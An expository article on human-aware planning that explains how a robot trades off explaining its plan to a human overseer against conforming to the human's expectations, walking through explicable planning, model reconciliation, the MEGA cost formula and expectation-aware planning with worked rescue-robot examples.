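# When an agent should explain and when it should act silently: weighing the cost of communication against the cost of behaviour

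## What the robot knows, what the human expects, and the choices when they differ

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. Human-aware planning is a younger branch that deals with robots and software agents whose work a person watches, directs or shares. Such an agent must weigh explaining its actions against behaving in a way that needs no explanation. Explaining takes time, bandwidth and attention, while behaving so that nothing needs explaining usually means doing the job less efficiently. Much of the research on this trade-off comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which uses one example repeatedly in its papers.

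*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a robot that scouts and photographs a collapsed building while a commander directs it from outside. Both start with the same blueprint, but rubble has closed some passages and fallen walls have opened others, and only the robot is there to find out which. The commander still judges its routes by the old blueprint, so a sensible route may appear to go through a wall or take a detour around an open corridor.

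In an invented floor plan, the robot has to photograph a room and can take any of three routes to it.

| Route | On the commander's map | In the building as it now stands |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 5 minutes | impassable (rubble) |
| Gap in a fallen wall | no such route | 8 minutes |
| Stairwell | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

The robot's best route is the gap. The commander expects the corridor, and has no idea that the gap exists.

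### Two models of one task

Planning researchers describe a task by its starting facts, its goal and the actions available. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can do it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. To move from the lobby into the corridor, the robot must be in the lobby and the way must be clear. Afterwards it is in the corridor and no longer in the lobby, and the cost is the minute the move took. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting facts to achieve the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

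A model consists of the starting facts, the goal and the actions, and the research depends on distinguishing two models. The *robot's model* is what the robot takes to be true of its task. The *mental model* is what the human believes the robot's model to be. A *model difference* is a fact on which the two differ. In the rescue case, all the differences concern the map, but they can also concern the goal or any other part of the model. For example, the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this would see these movements as a waste of time.

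The robot's model is more up to date than the commander's map, but it can still be wrong. The planner's mental model is likewise only an estimate of what the person believes; as Sreedharan and colleagues put it, "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning problems). The basic theory assumes that this estimate is right. It also assumes that the person can find the best plan in the mental model as well as a planner could, which is a lot to ask of a busy commander.

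With those assumptions, "looks odd to the human" gets an exact meaning. Write $M^R$ for the robot's model, $M^R_h$ for the mental model, $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan there. A plan can be the best available to the robot, so that $C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$, and still look bad to the person watching, because

$$C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

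The stairwell looks wasteful because the commander's mental model contains a lower-cost plan, which takes five minutes instead of twelve. A plan that cannot work in a model has infinite cost there, and this is how the commander sees the gap.

### Four choices, and two kinds of silence

The robot can take the gap and explain why. It can silently go the way the commander expects, as far as the building allows, or silently take the gap anyway. It can also choose a route somewhat closer to what the commander expects and explain whatever still looks odd.

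The robot says nothing in two of the options on that list, and the phrase "acting silently" tends to blur them. A log of the robot's messages would be empty in both cases, but the costs arise in different places.

Silently conforming to what a human expects makes a robot less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) illustrates this with a Mars rover watched by a Martian. A software update lets the rover carry all its samples at once, but the Martian learned an overcautious version of the rover's habits before the update. Once in position, the rover can photograph its target with a single action, but behaving as the Martian expects takes six, including collecting soil and rock it doesn't need.

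Silent deviation costs understanding. The robot gives up nothing, and the person is left to guess whether it has found something out, broken down or started on a different job. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a robot that someone has asked to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, smashing the bulbs may be cheapest, and a person who doesn't know about the trouble sees only a machine breaking things. (Explaining would help with the bafflement. It would do less for the bulbs.)

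### Conforming: explicable plans

The same paper, which later work cites by its 2017 publication, introduced explicable planning for tasks of this sort. An *explicable plan* is one that the agent can actually carry out and that comes as close as possible to what the human expects, even if it costs the agent more. Zhang and colleagues have the planner minimise

$$cost(\pi) + \alpha \cdot dist(\pi, \pi_h),$$

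where $\pi_h$ is the plan the human anticipates, $dist$ measures how far apart two plans are, and $\alpha$ sets how much the distance matters.

The robot has no direct access to $\pi_h$. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by assuming that people make sense of a plan by attaching a purpose to each action, such as collecting or storing. An action is inexplicable if nobody can attach a purpose to it, and a plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that do get one. The researchers collected purpose labels and trained a statistical model on them to predict how a person would label a new plan. These predictions then guided the planner.

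They then tried it on a physical robot building towers of blocks. Some blocks were heavier and harder for the robot to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's optimal plan could seem needlessly roundabout to a human. Thirteen people watched recordings of the optimal plan and the explicable plan for each of eight problems. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the optimal ones, and rated the plans 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility. The robot explained nothing in either condition, so this compares silent conformity with silent deviation fairly directly. However, the researchers picked problems where the optimal plan was likely to puzzle people, which favoured the explicable plans.

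The researchers measured the added plan length in a simulated rover world, using a version of the planner that favoured plans whose next task a person could easily guess, which also raised explicability. Its plans averaged about 24.6 steps, against 23.1 for an ordinary planner. The paper reports an increase of about 10%, but the averages in its table give between 6 and 7%. Either increase is small, but it may not be small elsewhere. In the example of the rover and the Martian, the plan grew from one action to six.

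### Explaining: model reconciliation

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) instead have the robot keep its optimal plan and change the human's mental model. Earlier planning systems had mostly justified their plans in terms of their own models, which the paper calls "soliloquy". That can work for an engineer debugging the planner, who already knows its model, but it does little for a commander with the wrong map.

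In their account an *explanation* is a set of model differences, told to the human so that the plan makes sense in the corrected mental model. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the explanation and $\widehat{M}$ is the mental model after hearing it, the explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}.$$

The robot's plan must now also be the best one in the human's model. Everything in $\mathcal{E}$ must agree with the robot's model, which rules out convenient lies.

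A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest explanation after which a given plan, optimal for the robot, is also optimal in the human's mental model. Reporting every difference between the robot's model and the human's would also be complete, but in a collapsed building that list could be very long, and most of it would be about places the robot will never go.

A complete explanation of the route through the gap contains two facts, that rubble blocks the corridor and that the wall is down. If the robot mentions only the wall, the commander accepts that the gap exists but still thinks the corridor takes five minutes and the gap eight, so the robot looks wasteful. If it mentions only the rubble, the commander expects it to take the stairwell, and it appears to be heading for a solid wall. With both facts, the commander can see that the gap is the best way in. The commander doesn't need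 to know about the other changes in the building, even if there are forty. The fact about the corridor matters even though the robot never goes there, because a complete explanation has to rule out the alternative the person had in mind as well as show that the robot's own route is possible.

A 2018 study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, examined whether people explain things this way when left to themselves. Participants played the robot, marking up a teammate's faulty map to justify a route. The twelve told only to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly reported every difference. The ten who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations, leaving out roughly what the theory predicts. The participants were small groups of students working with small maps and no time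 limit, and many in the larger group added free-text remarks that wouldn't fit in a list of map corrections.

Later facts can undo a minimally complete explanation. If the Fetch's user is told that driving requires a tucked arm, the tucking makes sense. If the user then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks faulty again, because the user hasn't been told that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Sreedharan and colleagues define a longer kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which no further true information can undo. In this example it takes two facts instead of one. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) also points out that a plan can have several smallest explanations, and that people don't find them equally good. The number of facts is therefore only a first approximation of how easy an explanation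 is to understand.

Reconciliation also requires the robot to work out what the human has got wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the human instead asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, and each question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem.

### Why neither method is enough alone

Conforming fails when the expected plan is impossible or would take far too much time or other resources. The mental model describes what someone believes, and the robot may be unable to act on it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives this as the reason a planner must always consult the robot's model too, and treat the human's expectations as a guide that may be wrong. In the invented building, the commander expects the robot to take the corridor, but the robot can't get down it. The closest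 it can come to the expected plan without explaining is to take the stairwell, which is four minutes slower than the gap and still looks wasteful to the commander.

Explaining fails when there is too much to explain. Even the smallest sufficient explanation can be long. For some of the rover's plans it contains six facts, which is a lot for an impatient listener. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that the commander may be running the entire rescue operation and have little attention to spare for one robot's map corrections. Sometimes the link to the robot can't carry the corrections.

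So it can make sense to combine explaining with changing the route. The robot takes the stairwell and reports one fact, that rubble blocks the corridor. On the commander's corrected map, the stairwell is the best route, so the commander is satisfied and the robot doesn't have to mention the fallen wall. This route takes twelve minutes and requires reporting one fact, while going through the gap takes eight minutes and requires reporting two. The better choice depends on how much four minutes matter in that building and how busy the commander is.

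*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* demonstrates a similar choice with a Fetch robot in a mock disaster site. The path the commander expects it to take is blocked. The robot can either clear rubble from another passage, which is costly, and explain one fact, or take its own best route and explain three. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations requires that one explanation, which earlier explicable planners could not provide. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, earlier work on explanation chose the plan first and then looked for the shortest explanation, so it could miss another plan of equal cost to the robot that needed less explaining. They propose choosing the plan and the explanation together to minimise the total cost of acting and communicating. Finding such a *balanced plan* requires a common scale for the cost of actions, measured in minutes, for example,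 and the cost of explanations, measured in facts.

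## How the costs are put on one scale

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, call their planner for this MEGA, short for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. It looks for the plan and the explanation that make this number as small as possible:

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

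Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts in the explanation. The bracketed term is the plan's cost to the robot minus the cost of the robot's best plan. The constant $\alpha$ converts this difference into an equivalent number of facts, so that the planner can add the two.

MEGA considers a plan only if the robot can carry it out and the plan is optimal in the human's mental model after the explanation. This rules out any plan that would still look even slightly wasteful to the human at that point, however low the plan's cost.

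Chakraborti and colleagues stress that the trade-off concerns a plan's extra cost over the robot's best plan, not its total cost. Subtracting the best plan's cost never changes which plan is chosen, because that cost is the same for every candidate. It does make the number easier to interpret, since an extra cost of zero means that the robot has given nothing up.

### What α means

The first term counts facts, so the second must be measured in facts too. α is therefore the number of extra facts the agent will explain to save one unit of action cost. If action cost is measured in minutes and α is 2, the robot will explain up to two more facts to finish a minute sooner. The inverse, 1/α, is how much longer the robot will take to avoid explaining one fact (thirty seconds in this case), which is probably easier to ask a commander about.

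In the invented building with three routes, going through the gap in the wall requires telling the commander two facts and adds no time, so it scores 2. Taking the stairwell requires telling the commander one fact and adds four minutes, so it scores 1 + 4α. The scores are equal when α is 0.25, where one fact counts as much as four minutes of the robot's time. The robot takes the stairwell if α is smaller and goes through the gap if α is larger. MEGA can't have the robot take the stairwell without an explanation, because the commander's map would still show a five-minute corridor.

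When α is zero, the planner ignores extra cost and looks for the shortest explanation. If the robot can carry out the plan the human expects, it does so and says nothing. Otherwise, it picks the plan it can justify with the fewest facts. Chakraborti and colleagues call this the most explicable plan, using "explicable" slightly differently from Zhang and colleagues, who scored a plan by the share of its actions that people could find a purpose for. In MEGA, a plan that differs greatly from what the human expected but needs only one fact to justify it is more explicable than a slightly different plan that needs two. With α at exactly zero, the planner also has no reason to prefer an eight-minute plan to an eighty-minute one if both need the same number of facts. A very small positive value would break the tie in favour of the quicker plan.

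When α is large, a small reduction in action cost outweighs any reduction in explanation, so the robot keeps its best plan and explains whatever that plan requires. If several plans tie for best, it chooses the one that needs the least explanation.

### Finding the switching points

The 2019 paper gives averages for three kinds of plan in a mock search-and-rescue task. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

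| Plan | Facts to explain | Plan cost | Extra cost | Number to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |

With α at zero the explicable plan wins, since its score is zero. As α rises, its large extra cost starts to tell. It draws level with the balanced plan when

$$10.5\alpha = 1 + 3\alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{7.5} \approx 0.13.$$

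From there the balanced plan is ahead, until it draws level with the robot's best plan when

$$1 + 3\alpha = 2.5, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Above 0.5 the robot does best to keep its own plan and explain it in full.

The same result is easier to see as action cost per fact. Moving from the best plan to the balanced plan saves 1.5 facts and adds 3 units of action cost, or 2 units per fact. Removing the last fact adds another 7.5 units. So if communicating a fact costs less than 2 units, the robot should explain everything. If it costs more than 7.5, the robot should do what the human expects and say nothing. Between those values, explaining one fact and taking a moderate detour has the lowest total cost.

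The formula selects the balanced plan for some values of α because cutting the first facts from the explanation raises the plan cost much less than cutting the last. Suppose the balanced plan had cost 12 instead of 8.5. It would still cost less than the explicable plan and need less explanation than the best one, but no value of α would select it, because the explicable plan would score better at low values, the best plan would score better at high values, and the two ranges would overlap. The cut-off is a plan cost of 11.8, which lies on the straight line between the two extremes. This is a general limitation of adding up weighted costs, and a commander might reasonably have preferred the plan that the formula can't select.

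This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of instances, with 124 for the robot's best plan, 25 for the balanced plan and 40 for the explicable plan. Some of the difference between 5.5 and 16 may come from the maps rather than the plans. A real planner would recalculate the switching points for each map, and some maps have no balanced plan worth choosing.

### The rover's choice

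The example of the rover watched by a Martian shows how much of this depends on the task. The Martian expects the rover to take six actions: sample the soil, transmit the soil data, drop the sample (a step the storage update has made unnecessary), sample the rock, transmit the rock data and finally take the picture. The rover can either follow this routine or explain up to six facts.

When α is zero, Chakraborti and colleagues' rover performs the whole routine. As α increases, the rover drops the needless steps and explains more. By the time α reaches 1, the planner selects the smallest complete explanation.

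A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If every action counts as one unit, the routine wastes five units and avoids explaining six facts, so the switching point is 1.2 facts per action. Six facts is the upper end, though, and shorter explanations would lower the switching point.

In the same paper, a robot bartender can do with one hand what onlookers expect to take two. They think it must put down the glass before picking up the shaker. At low α the bartender puts the glass down first, as they expect, and at higher values it holds both and explains. In the test problems where the robot's model and the mental model differed in ten places, the bartender's explanation needed six facts and the rover's needed between three and six. The first term of the formula therefore depends on how many of the human's errors affect the plan, and can stay small even when the human is wrong about many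 things.

### Charging for what stays unexplained

MEGA leaves out one of the robot's choices altogether, which is to do something that looks odd and not explain it. The textbook by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati adds this with a third cost. The planner now minimises

$$\alpha \times C(\pi) + \beta \times C(\mathcal{E}) + \gamma \times C_{IE}(\pi, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}).$$

$C(\pi)$ is the full cost of the plan. $C(\mathcal{E})$ is the cost of communication, including the robot's effort to send the explanation and the person's effort to understand it. $C_{IE}$ is the *inexplicability penalty*, the cost of whatever still looks wrong to the person after any explanation. $M^R_h + \mathcal{E}$ is the mental model after the explanation, written earlier as $\widehat{M}$.

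In MEGA, α is the exchange rate between action cost and facts, but in the longer formula it is only the weight on action cost. The exchange rate there is α divided by β, if every fact costs one unit. Readers moving between the paper and the book need to know which formula a given value of α comes from.

Sreedharan and colleagues also define two restricted forms of the problem. For *perfectly explicable plans*, the penalty must be zero, and the planner minimises α × plan cost + β × communication cost. This is MEGA's problem in different notation. For *perfectly explicable optimal plans*, the plan must also be one of the robot's lowest-cost plans, so the planner minimises only the communication cost. This gives the same answer as MEGA with a large enough α.

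The book compares the three versions on one map. The commander believes that the robot's expected route is open, but fire blocks it. The commander also believes that a passage on another route is closed, but it is clear. Both know about a third route, full of rubble that the robot can remove at some cost. To take its best route with a full explanation, the robot must report two facts. If it clears the rubble instead, it can be perfectly explicable by reporting only that the expected route is blocked. In the general version, with all three weights set to one and a cost of 50 for each fact reported, the robot clears the rubble and reports nothing, so the commander sees it ignore a route that looks open.

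Only the general formula can produce that last result. Both restricted forms require a penalty of zero, which amounts to making γ infinitely large, so an agent using either one will communicate as much as necessary rather than leave the commander slightly puzzled.

To see the effect of a finite penalty in the invented building, suppose each minute of travel costs 1, each fact communicated costs 5, and the penalty is the number of minutes by which the route seems too long on the commander's corrected map.

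| Route | What the robot reports | Travel | Communication | Penalty | Total if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | rubble and fallen wall | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gap | fallen wall only | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Stairwell | rubble only | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Stairwell | nothing | 12 | 0 | 7 | 19 |

With the same penalty per fact, the robot would take the stairwell and report the rubble under MEGA. Under the general formula, when γ is between 0.25 and about 1.33, it goes through the gap and mentions the wall, but leaves the commander not knowing why it didn't use the corridor. For smaller γ it takes the stairwell and says nothing, and for larger γ it takes the stairwell and reports the rubble, as it would under MEGA.

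The table leaves out going through the gap in silence because the robot would appear to the commander to walk through a wall, which makes the penalty infinite. To allow silence in such cases, a designer has to assign a finite penalty to behaviour that looks impossible. With γ at 1, any penalty below eight minutes would give the silent gap the lowest total cost. Eight seems low for appearing to walk through a wall, given that the silent stairwell already has a penalty of seven, but the theory doesn't determine the right figure.

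The three terms also leave out the cost of other decisions the human might make using a wrong map. If the robot reports only the fallen wall, the commander still believes that the corridor is open and may send a person down it. The penalty measures only how strange the robot's own route looks, and MEGA doesn't account for these other decisions either.

### Who sets the weights?

The designer chooses α, at least in the basic theory. Chakraborti and colleagues say the right α depends on who will be using the robot, and that the robot could vary it during a mission, for example when it gets a better connection. This is practical because MEGA's search doesn't depend on α, so the planner can keep its candidates and rescore them. They also propose learning α from how people respond to the robot, since some participants in their user study asked for explanations far more readily than others.

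How often a person asks is useful evidence about the person, but it says little about the robot's bandwidth or battery, which α is also supposed to cover. A more direct method might be to offer the commander actual choices. If someone would rather wait twelve minutes and hear one fact than wait eight and hear two, then one extra fact bothers them more than four extra minutes, and α should be below 0.25. A few such answers would narrow α down without anyone having to think about facts per minute in the abstract.

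The explanation term is also ambiguous, and its meaning differs between versions of the paper. In the earlier preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues present the trade-off as independent of the mental effort it demands of the human. The 2019 conference version counts that effort as part of the cost of explaining, along with the robot's cost of sending the message. The formula is the same in both, so the number of facts represents one cost in the preprint and two in the conference version.

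Either of those two costs can be high while the other is low. A rover on Mars may have a very narrow link to an attentive team, while a rescue robot with a good radio may be reporting to a commander who has no time to listen. The same α could suit both. But if the rover's link improves, its designer needs to know how much of the cost of communicating a fact came from bandwidth and how much from attention, and α doesn't record the two separately.

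### Can facts and minutes share a unit?

An exchange rate can put any two costs on one scale, but the same rate may not suit every fact and every moment. MEGA assigns the same cost to explaining "Rubble blocks the corridor" and "The robot is looking for a different person from the one you think", because each is a single model difference. The first is a small correction to a map, while the second changes part of the goal and could take a good deal longer to absorb. MEGA also assigns the same cost to the sixth fact as to the first, though starting to talk to a busy person probably has a cost of its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge some of this when they note that people can find one balanced solution more useful than another with the same cost.

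*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) later replaced the count with a general cost for explanations, so a designer can assign some facts a higher cost than others. It also treats messages as actions. The robot's plan might be to drive to the door, report that the corridor is blocked and go up the stairs, and each step, including the report, has a cost. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same trade-off, calls the results "self-explaining plans". Treating messages as steps is a tidier way to put everything on one scale, and it lets a designer include practical demands of communicating, such as driving to a spot with reception, but someone still has to decide what cost to give the report.

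*Expectation-Aware Planning* also relaxes what the human has to accept. Its basic definition requires only that the plan work in the corrected mental model, not that it be the best plan there. The robot could silently take the stairwell, since the commander can see that the stairs lead to the room, but it could not silently take the gap. Plans that look wasteful therefore carry no penalty, while plans that look impossible are ruled out, which puts the definition somewhere between MEGA and the three-term formula.

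The penalty for inexplicability raises the problem of units again. In the book's example with the rubble, the penalty grows exponentially with the cost difference that the human sees. An unexplained excess of three units adds about 20 to the total, four units about 55 and five units about 148. If communicating a fact adds 50, the robot would leave an excess of three units unexplained but would communicate a fact to remove an excess of four. That may be a fair picture of how bafflement grows, but it depends on the unit. If the designer switches from minutes to seconds, an excess of three becomes an excess of 180, and the exponential of 180 is larger than any penalty anyone would set for communicating a fact. Adjusting the weights would cancel out the change of unit if the penalty were linear, but with an exponential penalty no adjustment of γ will do so for every plan at once.

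### How large is large enough?

Chakraborti and colleagues claim that if α is set to the total number of differences between the robot's model and the mental model, MEGA will return the robot's best plan with the smallest explanation that any best plan needs. They reason that no explanation can be longer than the full list of differences, so the penalty for giving up the best plan should exceed anything the robot could save by explaining less.

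The argument works only if giving up the best plan adds at least one unit of cost. Suppose that the blocked corridor and the fallen wall are the only two changes in the invented building, so that α is 2. If costs are measured in minutes, the gap scores 2 and the stairwell scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the robot takes the gap, as expected. If costs are measured in hours, the stairwell's extra four minutes become a fifteenth of an hour. The stairwell then scores about 1.13 and the gap still scores 2, so the robot takes the stairwell, even though only the unit has changed.

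The condition can be put right in a line. Let $N$ be the number of model differences and $\Delta$ the gap in cost between the robot's best plan and its next cheapest one. The best plan scores at most $N$. Any worse plan scores at least $\alpha\Delta$, even if it needs no explanation. So the robot is certain to keep its best plan when

$$\alpha > \frac{N}{\Delta}.$$

If $\Delta$ is at least 1, setting α to $N$ is enough, apart from a possible tie. If the next cheapest plan is only a tenth of a unit worse, α may have to be ten times larger. But a much smaller value is often enough, as it was for the rover, because explanations are usually shorter than the full list of differences.

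The textbook makes this cost gap explicit and calls it the "optimality delta". Sreedharan and colleagues leave the action costs unchanged and adjust the message costs instead, setting them so low that they total no more than $\Delta$. They point out that $\Delta$ is hard to calculate exactly but is at least 1 if every action costs one unit.

For other tasks, the proposed lower bound is the difference between the two lowest action costs. That bound doesn't hold in general. If actions cost either 3 or 5, the bound is 2, but a plan made of two 3s and a plan made of a single 5 differ by only 1. It is safer to use a step size common to all the action costs. If every action takes a whole number of minutes, two plans with different durations must differ by at least a minute.

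A designer who always wants the robot's best plan can also avoid the question of how to scale the costs. The perfectly explicable optimal form requires that plan instead of using a large weight to favour it, so no choice of unit can make the robot take the stairs.

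## How a planner finds the best mix of words and actions

A planner has to find candidates before it can compare them with a formula. With ten model differences there are 1,024 possible explanations, from nothing to the full list, and each may make a different plan look best to the human. MEGA goes through corrected versions of the human's mental model and solves a planning problem in each. Expectation-aware planning treats messages as actions in the plan, each with a cost, so one search determines both what the robot does and what it explains.

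### Searching through corrected models

MEGA treats a model as a list of statements, such as "the corridor is clear at the start" or "driving requires a tucked arm". A statement only on the human's list is a misconception, and one only on the robot's list is something the human doesn't know. Each step of the search brings the human's mental model closer to the robot's by removing one misconception or adding one missing statement. Chakraborti and colleagues had earlier used such steps to explain plans that the robot had already chosen.

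Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, set the search out as a short program. In words, it goes like this:

1. Start with the uncorrected mental model and an empty explanation.
2. Take the waiting model with the fewest corrections and find the best plans in it.
3. Score the model by MEGA's formula, using whichever of those plans costs the robot least, and remember the lowest score so far.
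4. If one of those plans is also among the robot's own best plans, stop and return the candidate with the lowest score.
5. Otherwise, add every new model that is one correction away to the waiting list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the blocked corridor and the fallen wall are the only changes in the invented building. There are then four models to examine.

| What the robot explains | Best route on the commander's map | Extra time for the robot | Score |
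|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | corridor, 5 minutes | impossible | none |
| rubble | stairwell, 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 + 4α |
| fallen wall | corridor, 5 minutes | impossible | none |
| rubble and fallen wall | gap, 8 minutes | 0 | 2 |

The search stops at the last row, where the commander's best route is also the robot's. It then returns whichever of the two scores is lower. (With α at zero, a program has to reject the impossible routes explicitly, because their infinite cost would be multiplied by zero.)

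The search can safely stop there because it examines models in order of how many corrections they need. Suppose the first model to yield one of the robot's best plans needs $k$ corrections. Its extra cost is zero, so its score is $k$. Every model still waiting needs at least $k$ corrections, and no plan can cost the robot less than its best one, so none of those models can score below $k$.

That argument doesn't depend on α, so a single search examines every model that could be best at any value of α. But the planner has to keep more than the single best candidate. For each number of facts, it should record the lowest extra cost it found and the plan that achieves it. In the invented building, this list has two entries.

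MEGA's search stops when any of the robot's best plans becomes optimal for the human, whereas the search in the earlier work on explanation stopped at the first model in which one particular plan was optimal.

### How long the search takes

Each additional difference doubles the number of possible corrected models. The number MEGA must examine depends mostly on the length of the shortest sufficient explanation. If a collapsed building has forty changes but two facts are enough to justify the robot's best route, the search will examine at most 821 models. If six facts are needed, it must examine 760,099 models before it reaches the first one with six corrections. Examining each model requires solving a complete planning problem.

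Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search on three rover problems and three bartender problems, giving each problem two, seven and then ten model differences.

| Model differences | Possible corrected models | Shortest run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 128 | 5.8 seconds | 4,184 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 53 seconds | 5,576 seconds |

The longest run took more than an hour and a half. The length of the explanation affected the time here too. With ten differences, the two rover problems that needed three facts took 53 and 144 seconds, while the one that needed six took 1,062. The bartender's explanations were all the same length, but the times ranged from 953 to 5,576 seconds, so the underlying planning problem also makes a large difference.

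Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the robot spends this time while planning, so a person who wants an explanation doesn't have to ask for one and then wait. This helps most when the robot knows its task in advance. A robot that discovers another blocked corridor halfway through has to update its own model and search again.

### A shortcut that can miss the answer

These times come from a simplified program, MEGA-approx. The full MEGA has to check every optimal plan in each corrected model, because several plans may tie for best and the robot may be able to carry out only some of them. MEGA-approx checks only the first optimal plan its planner returns.

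With MEGA-approx, the robot may have to explain more than necessary because of how the planner breaks a tie. Suppose the invented building has two stairwells, east and west, each taking twelve minutes. The west one has flooded, and the commander doesn't know. Once the robot reports the rubble in the corridor, the two stairwells tie for best on the commander's map. Full MEGA checks both and finds that the robot can take the east stairwell after reporting that single fact. If MEGA-approx's planner happens to return the west stairwell, which the robot can't use, MEGA-approx discards the whole model. The robot then has to explain two facts at every value of α.

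Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that MEGA-approx is incomplete, meaning that it can miss solutions that exist. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues make it one of their main criticisms that the program tested in the earlier paper doesn't guarantee an optimal balanced plan. (Three of the four had also worked on the earlier paper.) They also consider the full version impractical, because it has to list all the optimal plans in model after model. A robot that must visit five rooms in any order may have 120 equally good plans in the starting model alone.

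### Making each explanation an action

Sreedharan and colleagues instead rewrite the whole problem, including human beliefs, as one ordinary planning problem, a method planning researchers call compilation. An existing planner can then solve it without being modified to handle humans or explanations.

The rewritten problem has three kinds of fact. The first kind describes the world as the robot knows it, such as whether a passage is clear. Each of these is paired with a second fact that describes what the human believes about the same thing. The third kind tracks the human's understanding of the robot's model. An explanation turns one of these facts on when it tells the human something new, or off when it corrects a misconception.

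As an example, Sreedharan and colleagues take a robot that can move from P1 to P2 only if the path is clear, watched by a human who thinks it can drive through debris. In the rewritten problem, the robot can make this move only if

- the robot is at P1;
- the human believes that the robot is at P1;
- the path from P1 to P2 really is clear; and
- the human believes that the path is clear, if the robot has explained that moving requires a clear path.

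After the move, the robot is at P2 and no longer at P1, and the human believes the same. The robot uses a separate action to explain that moving requires a clear path. This action has no preconditions, its only effect is to turn on the relevant switch, and it has a cost like any other action.

This explanation can only make the robot's own move harder to justify, because it adds a condition that the human will now check. A planner that only needs its plan to look workable would never give it. The explanation becomes worth giving when the plan must also look like the best one, because it can rule out a debris-filled shortcut that the human would otherwise have preferred.

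Planning about who believes what is undecidable in its most general form, which means that no program can solve every case. Sreedharan and colleagues keep the problem manageable by assuming that the human sees every message, believes each fact to be either true or false, and has no beliefs that the robot doesn't know about. The robot also doesn't reason about what the human thinks the robot thinks the human believes. These assumptions exclude a commander who is unsure of a fact or misses a message.

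The conditions on each action guarantee only that the human will think the plan can work. To ensure that it also looks optimal, Sreedharan and colleagues add a test whenever the planner completes a plan. The planner calculates the lowest possible cost in the corrected mental model and rejects the plan if the human would see a lower-cost one. It needs to calculate this minimum only once for each set of explained facts. The new method therefore still solves planning problems in corrected mental models, but only for sets of facts that appear in otherwise promising plans.

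### The door and the corridor

Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrate the method on the textbook's rescue map, which has a blocked corridor, an open passage and a rubble-filled route. The robot has to get from P1 to P17. The commander wrongly thinks that the corridor from P16 to P17 is clear, that fire has blocked the passage from P2 to P3, and that a door at P8 is locked.

Every action costs 10, except going through a door, which costs 20, and clearing rubble, which costs 50. The robot's best route takes eight moves through P2 and P3 and costs 80. To make this route look optimal, the robot must explain that the passage is clear and that the corridor is blocked. The route through the door costs 100, but the robot only has to explain that the corridor is blocked.

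| Plan | Plan cost | Facts explained | Total if a message costs 1 | Total if a message costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
| Through the door | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

With messages at 1, the planner chooses the best route and explains both facts. With messages at 100, it sends the robot through the door and explains one. Sreedharan and colleagues tried only these two prices, but it's easy to find where the choice changes. If a message costs $c$, the totals are equal when

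$$80 + 2c = 100 + c, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 20.$$

The detour adds 20 units of action and saves one message, so it's worth taking when a message costs more than 20.

(Two slips in the paper could confuse anyone checking these figures. The printed door plan leaves out the move from P14 to P18, without which the robot can't make its last move, from P18 to P17. Leaving it out would make the plan cost 90 and put the switching price at 10. The paper also places the blocked corridor between P16 and P17 on the map and in the printed plans, but between P15 and P16 when discussing them.)

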